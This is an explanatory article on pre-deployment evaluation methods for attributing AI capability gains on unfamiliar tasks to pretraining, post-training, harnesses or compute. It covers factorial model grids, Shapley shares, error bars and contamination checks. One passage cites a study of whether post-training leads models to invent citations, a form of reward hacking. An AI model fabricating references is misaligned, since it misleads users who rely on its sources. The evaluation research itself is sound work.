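# How pre-deployment evaluations can tell whether gains on unfamiliar tasks come from training scale or post-training

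## What a gain is and where it can come from

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI model before its developer releases it. The developer's own staff do much of the testing, though outside testers such as government institutes sometimes get early access. Most tests measure what a model can do. Some evaluators also want to know why a new model can do more than the last one, partly because the answer helps them judge which safety measures will still work for the next model. This is harder to find out, because a large language model goes through several stages of training and then runs inside software that gives it instructions, tools and memory, and a developer can raise a test score by improving any of these. Tasks unlike anything in the training data are the most interesting case, since the model can't succeed at them by recalling similar examples.

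OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and has since presented a successor in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based puzzle games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, gets no instructions, and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), humans can solve every game, while frontier systems scored below 1% in March 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives scores of 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, two earlier OpenAI models. Astra scored 62.7%, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which makes the test. These percentages depend on how many moves a model needs compared with people, so they are not simply shares of games solved.

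Suppose an evaluator had access to Astra before release and had to explain those 55 points. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". That may well be true, but the announcement doesn't state how much each contributed. It also compares Astra's score of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different test programs, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. On the program that produced Sol's 7.8%, Astra's best score was 62.7%. Astra gained the other 37 points when ARC Prize changed the software around the model without changing the model itself.

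### What a higher score can hide

A gain is a difference between two scores on the same tasks under the same conditions. Measuring that difference does not establish what caused it.

A gain is evidence about new tasks only if the tasks tested are unfamiliar, meaning that their instances, their format or the skill they demand are absent from the model's training data, as far as anyone can check. ARC-AGI-3 games are an example. Their designers ruled out letters, numbers and recognisable objects, and required each game to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. As a practical check, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

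Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. GitHub is a common source, because researchers post benchmarks there, often with the answers. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on building a reasoning model, says that adding data meant to improve coding also raised scores on obscure general knowledge, which it attributes to leaked test items. The company filters out near-copies, but the report acknowledges that the filters are imperfect. OpenAI was also worried about contamination when testing Astra's ability to write software exploits, so it built a second test from vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%, against 100% and 78.5% on the older test. The drop doesn't measure contamination, because the newer vulnerabilities may just be harder, but Astra's lead on such recent material is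 hard to attribute to memorization.

Task familiarity is subtler, because a model can have practised a kind of task, or only its format, without having seen any test items. The two earlier ARC benchmarks present puzzles as grids of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colour code, yet the model's reasoning used the correct code, referring to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". The Foundation concludes in *ARC-AGI-3* that ARC material was well represented in training. A developer could create this familiarity by having a model generate similar puzzles, checking the solutions automatically and training on the successful ones, perhaps millions of them. This would raise the score even if the private test puzzles stayed secret.

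### How developers make a frontier model

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text and code, and training slightly adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, after each error. Microsoft AI used 30 trillion tokens for pretraining. An evaluator can hold pretraining fixed by comparing versions of a model built from the same pretraining run.

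Mid-training continues next-token training on selected data. Microsoft AI added 3.55 trillion tokens with an emphasis on science, mathematics and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller model family whose data, code and weights are public. Its mid-training used 100 billion tokens, including instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the models for later stages. Microsoft AI did not train its model on such reasoning traces before reinforcement learning.

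That difference complicates evaluation. The model after these two stages is the base model (Microsoft AI's is MAI-Base-1), and two developers' base models may already contain quite different amounts of what others would teach later. Base models are also hard to test fairly. MATH, a widely used mathematics benchmark, requires the final answer to be inside a particular typesetting command, and a base model can fail an item only because it omits the command. Multiple-choice tests require a skill that, Microsoft AI notes, emerges in pretraining only at surprisingly large scale.

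Post-training is everything done to the weights afterwards. It usually starts with fine-tuning on examples of good answers to a range of requests, which the model learns to reproduce. Ettinger and colleagues then add preference tuning, which uses pairs of a better and a worse answer. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model makes many attempts at, say, a programming problem, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Microsoft AI ran this over thousands of steps for three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, then merged their abilities into a single model.

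Holding post-training fixed means applying the same recipe to two different base models, which normally only the developer can do. An evaluator can at least ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at particular points in training. Olmo 3's developers released all of theirs, including the one from after mid-training and before any fine-tuning. They also published a training calendar for their 32-billion-parameter model, with about 47 days for the base stages and about 9 for post-training.

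After that the weights stop changing, but scores can still change a lot depending on the harness, the program that supplies the model with prompts, tools, memory and retries. OpenAI found that the ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. When its engineers kept the reasoning and summarised the old record instead, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Scores also depend on thinking time, the compute a model uses on one answer. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at the "low" effort setting and 62.7% at the maximum. Oddly, it scored higher with the effort set to none (35.2%) than at "low".

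An evaluator can fix the prompt, harness and thinking time without anyone's help, but fixing them doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that discards that reasoning may handicap them more than a rival's models.

### Three questions in one

Asking whether a gain came from scale or post-training raises at least three separate questions, and a single gain can have a different kind of answer to each.

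One question is whether the gain came from pretraining or from post-training. A developer can test this by changing one and leaving the other alone. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* gives the example of OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose second version raised its average score on several evaluations from 35 to 48, while its developers left most of pretraining unchanged. Most of that gain presumably came from the later stages. Gains at the frontier are rarely so easy to attribute, because developers change everything at once and the stages affect each other. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, doubts that pretraining and reinforcement learning should count as separate stages. "Reasoning models don't learn how to think in a vacuum," he says in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models discover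 novel insights*. If a better base model makes the same reinforcement learning more productive, part of the combined gain depends on both and can't be credited to either alone.

A separate matter is whether the developer spent more compute or used its compute better. Pretraining can improve because the model is larger or sees more text, and it can improve because the data are cleaner or the architecture is better. Microsoft AI has a measure for this, which it calls efficiency gain. Its researchers train a series of models of increasing size with the old recipe and fit a curve,

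L = A·C^(−α) + E,

where L is the error in predicting held-out text, C is the training compute, A and α describe how the error falls as compute grows, and E is a floor that no amount of compute removes. They then train a model with the new recipe, read off the curve how much compute the old recipe would have needed for the same error, and divide by what the new one actually used. A result of 1.3 means the old recipe would have cost 30% more. The ratio can mislead if it comes only from small models, since Microsoft AI finds that the benefits of new methods and datasets often shrink as compute increases. Outsiders seldom have the numbers to do this at all. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the pretraining-loss figures that OpenAI has published and wishes the chart had training compute on its axis.

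A gain can come from both scale and post-training, because post-training is a stage of training that can itself be scaled up. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably took less total training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. On a far smaller budget, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a run that seemed to have levelled off. After a restart and 2,000 more steps, accuracy under lenient marking rose from 0.300 to 0.408. An evaluator could correctly credit that rise to either post-training or more compute.

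The remaining question is whether training created an ability or elicited one. Elicitation brings out something the model could already do, by prompting, tools or light training. Creation lets it do what it could not do before, even with many attempts. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, show why a score cannot tell these apart. Reinforcement learning for language models often maximises reward while penalising distance from the starting model, and the ideal result of that trade is

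q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β).

Here p₀ is the probability that the base model gives answer y to prompt x, q is the probability after training, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The formula rescales the base model's probabilities, so an answer with a p₀ of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1% of tries, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the success rate rises from 1% to over 99%, which would look like a new ability on a benchmark.

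A language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, so Li and Liu draw the line at what a model can reach within a finite budget of attempts and search, which they call its accessible support. The training method alone doesn't settle whether a gain falls inside or outside that support. Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model may carry over something new, and reinforcement learning with a heavy penalty may only make old behaviour more reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* gives a small example of the latter. It looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once.

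The literature offers two competing accounts of post-training. In the elicitation account, pretraining creates abilities and later stages draw them out. Pachocki describes AI development this way in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026). A developer builds a large computer, pretrains a model on it, and then elicits the model's latent abilities through prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. He calls this account simplified but informative, and allows that progress in algorithms can blur the phases. Raschka similarly holds that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it. In the other account, reinforcement learning can add abilities that the base model lacked. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving the small steps a model can already perform lets it construct long chains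 of reasoning that were absent before. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes that which account applies depends on what the base model can already do. If it sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning amplifies them. If it has every component skill but hardly ever combines them, reinforcement learning can teach the combination, provided some complete solutions turn up during training. If it lacks the component skills, it probably needs more mid-training or fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can do much.

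## Comparing model versions one change at a time

To change one stage of training at a time, an evaluator needs four models, one for each combination of old or new base model and old or new post-training. Two of these are the old and new releases, which already exist. The developer makes the other two by applying the old post-training to the new base model and the new post-training to the old base model. All four models then attempt the same unfamiliar tasks with the same prompt, tools and token budget.

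Applying the old post-training to the new base model shows what the developer would have gained from better pretraining alone (counting mid-training as pretraining). Applying the new post-training to the old base model shows how good the previous model could have been if the developer had known its current post-training methods then. This second result also matters for safety, because someone who already has the old weights might later apply newer methods to them.

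### Why only the developer can make the mixed models

An outsider can't make the two mixed models from the two releases, because that requires the developer's training data, its programs for grading answers and a lot of compute. Most companies don't even let outsiders query their base models, which is why *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of whether post-training makes models invent references, used open models for its main tests. When a company offers only finished models, outsiders can't tell whether a result comes from post-training or from something else about that particular model.

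Evaluators can fill in part of the grid with open models. The citation study used versions of Tülu 3, a published post-training recipe, built on Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Because the recipe is the same and every stage is public, anyone can compare both sizes with and without post-training. Evaluating a developer's new release is different, because the old model also had post-training and the evaluator wants to know what the newer post-training added. Researchers can also train their own models for the comparison. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) describes four models pretrained with different amounts and kinds of reasoning data, including one with none. All four then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

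Even the developer may struggle to make a fair comparison. If the old reinforcement learning used problems that the new base model already finds easy, nearly every attempt will succeed and the model will learn little from them. The developer could choose harder problems, but then it would no longer be testing the old post-training. A reasonable compromise is to keep the old data, rewards and compute, and retune only technical settings such as the size of each training step. The developer should decide this before seeing any scores, because otherwise it could keep adjusting any mixed model whose scores it didn't like.

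Using one prompt for every model can also skew the comparison. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, compared base models with their post-trained versions in a shared text format. Switching a post-trained model from its usual chat format to the shared one changed its answers about as much as replacing it with a neighbouring model. The researchers kept the post-trained models' results from both formats and used those from the shared format for the comparison. The full grid has an advantage here because all four models are post-trained, so the evaluator never has to test a base model in a harness that suits it badly.

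### Dividing up the gain

Suppose the four models achieve these success rates. The numbers are invented.

| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 5% | 30% |
| New base model | 20% | 67% |

The new release scores 67% and the old one 5%, a gain of 62 points. To find out how many of these points came from pretraining, an evaluator could start from the old release and replace the base model first. This raises the score to 20%, which attributes 15 points to pretraining and the other 47 to post-training. The evaluator could instead replace the post-training first, which raises the score to 30%, and then the base model, which raises it to 67%. This attributes 25 points to post-training and 37 to pretraining. Both calculations are correct and add up to 62 points.

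They disagree because the two changes do more together than their separate effects would suggest. Separately they add 15 and 25 points, which would bring the old model to 45%. The new model actually scores 67%. The missing 22 points are the interaction:

67 − 20 − 30 + 5 = 22.

Whichever change comes last in the calculation gets all 22 points of the interaction. The Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a joint payoff among players, avoids choosing an order by averaging each change's contribution over all possible orders. Here there are only two orders, so pretraining gets (15 + 37)/2 = 26 points and post-training gets (25 + 47)/2 = 36, which gives each change half of the interaction.

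Researchers have used this method to explain AI progress. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) divided improvements in image recognition between algorithms, compute and data, and attributed 25% to 70% to algorithms in most cases. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) did the same for text prediction. It attributed about 93% of the improvement between an early transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) and GPT-3 to larger models and more data. Neither study trained the missing combinations. Both estimated the combinations' scores with an equation fitted to published models, so the accuracy of the shares depends on the accuracy of the equation. A developer that trains the combinations can measure their scores directly.

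A claim like "58% of the gain came from post-training" means little unless readers know what the change was added to. In the example, 58% is the Shapley share (36 of 62 points). From the same four scores, a company could accurately report post-training's share as 76% (47 of 62) if it wanted to stress post-training, or 40% (25 of 62) if it wanted to stress pretraining.

I think the two unaveraged figures are often more useful than their average, the Shapley value, because people can use each to answer a practical question that the average doesn't help with. Someone worried about the old weights leaking needs to know how much the new post-training would add to the old model's score, which is 25 points. Someone deciding whether the new release would still be dangerous without its new post-training needs to know how far its score would fall, which is 47 points.

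### Percentages and log-odds

The interaction also depends on the unit of measurement. A five-point improvement from 1% to 6% is a sixfold increase in successes, while one from 50% to 55% is only a 10% increase. For this reason, statisticians often use odds, the number of successes per failure. A success rate of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, 20% is 1 to 4, 30% is 3 to 7, and 67% is about 2 to 1.

In the example, the new base model multiplies the odds by 4.75 when the post-training is old (from 1/19 to 1/4). The new post-training multiplies them by 8.14 when the base model is old (from 1/19 to 3/7). If the two changes worked independently in this sense, the new release would have odds of

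1/19 × 4.75 × 8.14 ≈ 2.04,

which is a success rate of 67%. That is exactly what it scored, to the nearest point. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

| Model | Success rate p | Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| Old base, old post-training | 5% | −2.94 |
| New base, old post-training | 20% | −1.39 |
| Old base, new post-training | 30% | −0.85 |
| New base, new post-training | 67% | 0.71 |

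The interaction is 0.71 + 1.39 + 0.85 − 2.94, which is about zero. Pretraining now accounts for 1.56 of the 3.65 units gained, or 43%, and the order of the changes no longer matters.

The new base model clearly made the new post-training more effective when the gain is measured in percentage points, but not when it is measured in log-odds. Neither unit is right for every question. Percentage points are the natural choice for estimating how many more tasks a user could complete. An interaction that disappears in log-odds is weak evidence that the two changes reinforce each other in some deeper way, because it may only reflect where the scores lie between 0% and 100%. An evaluator should therefore choose the unit in advance and publish all four scores.

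There are other reasons to expect the stages to affect each other. Qu reviews experiments in which researchers varied the pretraining data and found that reinforcement learning tended to amplify the patterns models had learned from it. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) compared 18 post-training runs from two small starting models, problem by problem, on up to 1,532 competition mathematics problems. Runs from the same starting model largely improved on the same rarely solved problems, but the correlation between the two starting models was only 0.25. However, one of the two had already been fine-tuned on reasoning generated by DeepSeek's R1 model, so the result shows that post-training depends on the checkpoint it starts from, but not that pretraining caused the difference.

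This dependence can also hide progress in pretraining. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a development process in which researchers repeatedly gave partly trained models some post-training to see how much they could still improve. It argues that pretraining may be making real progress even when the base model's scores don't improve, if later training can produce larger gains as a result. An evaluator who compared only base models would miss that progress.

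### How precise the comparison is

Suppose each of the four models attempts 200 tasks once. If about half the attempts succeed, the standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 3.5 points. The interaction combines all four scores. If their errors are independent, the variances add, so the standard error of the interaction is √4 × 3.5, or about 7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 14 points in each direction, so an interaction of 22 points would be distinguishable from zero, but one of 10 points would not. The Shapley shares are more precise, with a standard error of about 3.5 points, because each score has a weight of only one half.

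Log-odds comparisons are especially imprecise when scores are low. At 5%, the old release solves only about 10 of its 200 tasks, so a few lucky successes would change its odds a lot. For the example's four scores, the interaction in log-odds is about zero, with a 95% interval of roughly ±0.84. The new release's odds could therefore be anywhere from less than half to more than double what independent effects would predict. More than half of the variance in the interaction estimate comes from the old release's score.

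Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to get more precision from the same tasks. A score varies because the evaluator happened to pick these tasks and not others, and because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. With n tasks and K attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n,

where x is the model's true success rate on a task and σ² is the variance of a single attempt at it. More attempts shrink only the second term. In Miller's illustration, where true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two attempts per task cut the total variance by a third and four attempts cut it by half. Even unlimited attempts can't cut it by more than two thirds.

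Giving all models the same tasks reduces the other term. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the others, so an unusually hard set lowers all four scores, and much of the effect cancels out when the evaluator subtracts them. This requires calculating the contrast for each task and then averaging, instead of comparing four published averages. With Miller's spread of success rates and an assumed correlation of 0.5 between any two models, the standard error of the interaction with 200 tasks is as follows.

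| | One attempt per task | Four attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each model | 7.1 points | 5.0 points |
| Same tasks for all models | 6.5 points | 4.1 points |

Testing two models on the same tasks helps only a little at first, because random variation in single attempts dominates the error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that this is typical when comparing pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard error of the difference between two typical models is about 6 points with an ordinary comparison, 4 points with a task-by-task comparison, and 1 to 2 points if the evaluator also averages over many answers. Wang also compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint. Their difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task and 3.5 after averaging over five successive checkpoints.

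Miller advises against trying to reduce luck by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, because this changes the behaviour being tested and can make the differences between tasks larger.

A bigger problem for unfamiliar tasks is that they often come in families. If an evaluator writes 10 new games with 20 levels each, a model that works out a game may pass most of its levels, so the 200 results provide much less information than results from 200 separate tasks would. Miller found that accounting for such groups made the standard error up to three times as large on a real reading test. The evaluator needs to add more games, since adding more levels won't fix this.

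These calculations also leave out chance variation in training. If the developer repeated the old post-training on the new base model with a different random seed, it would get a somewhat different model. Repeating the training a few times would show how much the models vary, although few developers would want to pay for that at full scale.

### METR's study of GPT-4

In March 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a study that covers part of this grid. METR wanted to know how much margin a safety test should leave for later improvements to the model. OpenAI had given METR access to the GPT-4 base model, so it could compare that model with two later versions, released in March and June 2023.

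The researchers collected 195 tasks in 12 families. Some involved working on a computer, such as fixing a faulty server, building a small website or copying a simple online game. Others were questions that needed research or estimation, and three families of these questions made up 55% of the total weight. METR had not used any of the tasks while developing its agents and believed none were in the models' pretraining data. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point scores had stopped rising. This limit was meant to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needed.

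With a simple harness, the base model succeeded on 5±2% of the tasks and the June 2023 release on 30±6% (95% confidence intervals). METR then gave the June model tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These additions raised the score to 38±6%. The 8-point gain was not statistically significant, and it was about a third of the 25-point gain from OpenAI's post-training.

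METR also ran its best harness on GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's weaker model. Switching from that model to GPT-4 improved the score by about as much as GPT-4's post-training had. The post-training comparison kept the GPT-4 base model fixed, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 differ in both base model and post-training, so the similar gains don't show that post-training was worth one generation of scale. METR avoided this problem elsewhere by leaving out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably had a different base model. To separate the two effects here, it would also have needed to test a GPT-3.5 base model and a version of it with GPT-4's post-training.

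The study's caveats mostly concern the size of these numbers. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and thinks that more effort would have raised the 5%. It chose tasks that seemed suited to the agents of the time, and included some families only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task in them. This probably exaggerated the differences between models in that range. METR may also have underestimated the remaining room for improvement, partly because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and skipped several obvious techniques. It did most of its tuning on GPT-4 and applied the results to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the gap between those two models may be too large.

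I think the study is good evidence that post-training made a big difference to a 2023 model's ability to act as an agent. But it's a poor guide to how much post-training and scale each contribute in a current model, whose base training may already include material that GPT-4 was first trained on in post-training.

### Similar comparisons with newer models

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested recent open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. To help the base models, the paper presented each task as a log to continue, with the first three steps from another model's attempt. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B solved 34.2% as a base model and 49.4% after its post-training. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 went from 37.7% to 74.0%. These base models did far better than GPT-4's base model, but on different tasks. Public GitHub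 problems also can't count as unfamiliar.

The post-trained models used the ordinary harness without the opening steps, so Qin and colleagues call the comparison descriptive and don't use it to measure the effect of post-training. On a sample of 100 tasks, changing only how the log was written raised the Qwen base model's score from 4% to 33%, so METR's caveat about its day or two of prompting seems important.

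In an experiment closer to the ideal grid, the same researchers gave four base models the same light fine-tuning on 70,000 examples.

| Model | Base model | After the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B | 7.1% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2% | 37.5% |

Qin and colleagues wanted to check whether the order of the models stayed the same, and it did. We can also treat Qwen3-30B as an old base model and Qwen3.5-35B as a new one. The newer model leads by 26.9 points before fine-tuning and by 17.9 points after it, an interaction of −9 points. The interaction is also negative in log-odds, since fine-tuning roughly tripled the older model's odds of success but raised the newer one's by only 15%. This is the reverse of the invented example. The newer model may already have learned in pretraining most of what fine-tuning would have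 added. But the base models also benefited from the three opening steps, which may have helped some of them more than others, so four scores like these can't establish whether this explains the smaller gap.

Another experiment by Qin and colleagues suggests how pretraining could produce gains that might otherwise come from post-training. They followed their own unreleased model through five stages of next-token training. Its score rose from 10.2% to 27.3% in the third stage, when the training data first included text resembling records of agents at work. In a grid with only two factors, this jump would count as a pretraining gain, even though other developers might save such data for post-training. The third stage also introduced training on documents four times as long, and Qin and colleagues note that they can't separate the effects of the two changes. To isolate mid-training, a developer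 would need to treat it as a third factor and make eight models instead of four.

### Converting gains into compute

It is hard to know whether ten points on one test is a bigger improvement than ten points on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique. Evaluators measure the score of a model trained with compute C, with and without the technique. They then estimate C′, the compute at which a model without the technique would match the higher score. The gain is C′/C. Microsoft AI's efficiency gain follows the same logic but uses errors in predicting text, while the compute-equivalent gain usually relies on test scores.

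The simplest way to estimate how much training compute an improvement is equivalent to is to find a small model that, with the improvement, beats a larger model without it. In one experiment, a 6-billion-parameter model generated 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model, trained as a checker, picked the best. Together they beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had no checker and had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. On that test, the checker therefore helped the small model more than increasing its training compute about 26-fold would have.

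When there is no such pair, researchers have to fit a curve relating score to compute. Suppose 200 times the compute raises a score from 52% to 72%, and a technique raises it by 8 points. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the technique is worth 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues used both methods on published results and found that most techniques they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning for these techniques usually took less than 1% of the original training compute. They also included prompting and agent software, which don't change the model's weights.

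Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* later applied the measure to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It estimated that GPT-4o would have needed on the order of 10 times more pretraining compute to match o1 on three science and mathematics tests. The estimate covers everything that distinguished o1, including its longer thinking time, so it doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

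The choice of curve can change the answer considerably. If the new base model in the invented grid differs from the old one only in having used 10 times the compute, then the extra compute raised the score by 15 points and new post-training raised it by 25. Assuming that percentage points rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the post-training gain is equivalent to using 10^(25/15), or 46 times the compute. Assuming a straight line in log-odds instead, it is equivalent to using 10^(2.10/1.56), or 22 times the compute. With scores for just two sizes of model, the evaluator can't tell which line is better.

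The gain from a change can also depend on the model's size. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes better software as shifting the whole curve of ability against compute to the left. One number describes that shift at every size only if the curve keeps its shape, and often it doesn't. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which used text-prediction error instead of test scores, estimated that the transformer was worth 7.2 times the compute of earlier designs, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two innovations whose benefits grow with scale, so the gain depends heavily on the compute at which it is measured. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes an attempt to test this dependence directly by adding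 techniques to a scaled-down GPT-2, including layer normalization, which had helped at every size.

An evaluator also cannot use these gains to fill in the missing cells of a grid. Two techniques that are each worth 10 times the compute are unlikely to be worth 100 times as much together, and Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish as developers add more techniques. Eli and Joel, who extended this work for the AI safety organisation SaferAI, concluded that the existing data were insufficient and called for experiments on how techniques combine.

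The measure fails when more compute barely improves the score. On the MATH benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter version of Google's Minerva, a language model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned mathematical text, beat a 540-billion-parameter model without that fine-tuning, so the gain was at least 67. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a line instead, they got 1,700, or 1.2 million if the model also took a majority vote among its answers. They found some of these estimates implausibly high. If the line fitted to models without the technique is almost flat, extending it to the higher score gives an enormous number, and if it is completely flat, the gain cannot be calculated.

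On unfamiliar tasks, extra compute alone could easily fail to match a gain from post-training. If larger models with the same post-training had stayed below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, for example, no multiple of compute would have matched Astra's 62.7%. The evaluator could still report the scores from the grid, but would have to leave the compute-equivalent gain blank.

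## Building a suite of tasks the model has not met

If the new model was trained on a kind of task and the old one wasn't, a four-model comparison will still divide the gain between pretraining and post-training, but part of that gain will come from familiarity with that kind of task. To measure performance on unfamiliar tasks, an evaluator has to decide how new the tasks should be, then check them against everything each model was trained on.

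### Grades of novelty

The least novel tasks are new problems of a familiar type, such as a school mathematics problem with a new story and new numbers. A model can't reproduce a memorized answer, but it can apply the method it learned from thousands of similar problems.

Testing a known skill in a new format moves the task further from the training data. For example, an evaluator could scatter the numbers from an arithmetic problem through a long email thread. If a model fails, the cause may be the format rather than the arithmetic.

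The most demanding tasks require the model to learn new rules or skills during the test. The games in ARC-AGI-3 do this, but simpler tasks can too. Suppose an evaluator defines a ∘ b as the remainder when 3a + 2b is divided by 7, so that 2 ∘ 5 = 2. A model given this formula only has to apply it, as it has applied many others, even though the symbol is unfamiliar. Giving the model a dozen worked examples instead tests whether it can learn a new rule, because it has to find the rule itself.

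### Two kinds of training data

A task can appear in the data for one stage of training but not the other. People wrote most of the pretraining data, but developers often use other models to generate practice problems and answers for post-training. Searching the pretraining data would not find those problems and answers.

In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to build 1,535 practice tasks for a computer's command line. They recorded another model's attempts and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on 2,852 of the recordings. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of similar work, rose by 14.2%. The researchers removed overlaps with the test before training, so the test problems were presumably new to the model, but post-training had made that kind of problem familiar. Scores on two tests of other practical work rose by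 more than 11%, which suggests that some of the benefit extended beyond the command line.

Pretraining data and fine-tuning data can also end at different dates. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) examined Vicuna, an early open chatbot. Its pretraining data ended in August 2022, but its fine-tuning data came from conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched three months later. Those conversations included 33 problems about whether one sentence follows from another. On a test of this skill, Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher than LLaMA, the pretrained model it was built on. The 33 problems may not be the reason, though, because Alpaca, another chatbot built on LLaMA, gained 24.2 points on a test for which Li and Flanigan found no examples in its fine-tuning data.

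An evaluator comparing an old model with a new one must consider four datasets, the pretraining and post-training data for each model. Suppose the old model's data end in June 2025 and the new model's in March 2026. A problem published in December 2025 is new to the old model but may be familiar to the new one, so a gain on it may come from having seen the problem in training. The evaluator therefore needs to test both models on tasks newer than all four datasets.

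### Writing tasks in private

The most direct way to get new tasks is to pay people to write them, then keep them secret. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* to test how far models had overfitted to GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Their writers looked at three GSM8K problems and then wrote new ones requiring a similar number of steps, without using language models. Reviewers checked the drafts, and a second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed this stage. A further audit and some adjustments to match GSM8K left 1,205 problems, which the researchers named GSM1k.

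Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families showed the most consistent drops, while the frontier models of 2024 did about equally well on both. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, dropped by 6% but still solved over half of the new problems. Its GSM8K score was somewhat inflated, but it could clearly do school mathematics.

If evaluators write new test items and keep them private, a model can't have memorized the answers unless a writer unknowingly reproduced a puzzle they once read. The kind of task may still be familiar, though. GSM1k's writers, for example, deliberately imitated the well-known benchmark GSM8K.

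### Using tasks newer than the training data

An evaluator can avoid the work of writing tasks by collecting ones that appeared after the training data ended, such as recent exam questions or newly reported software faults. OpenAI did this in its second exploit test for Astra, which used vulnerabilities from the summer of 2026.

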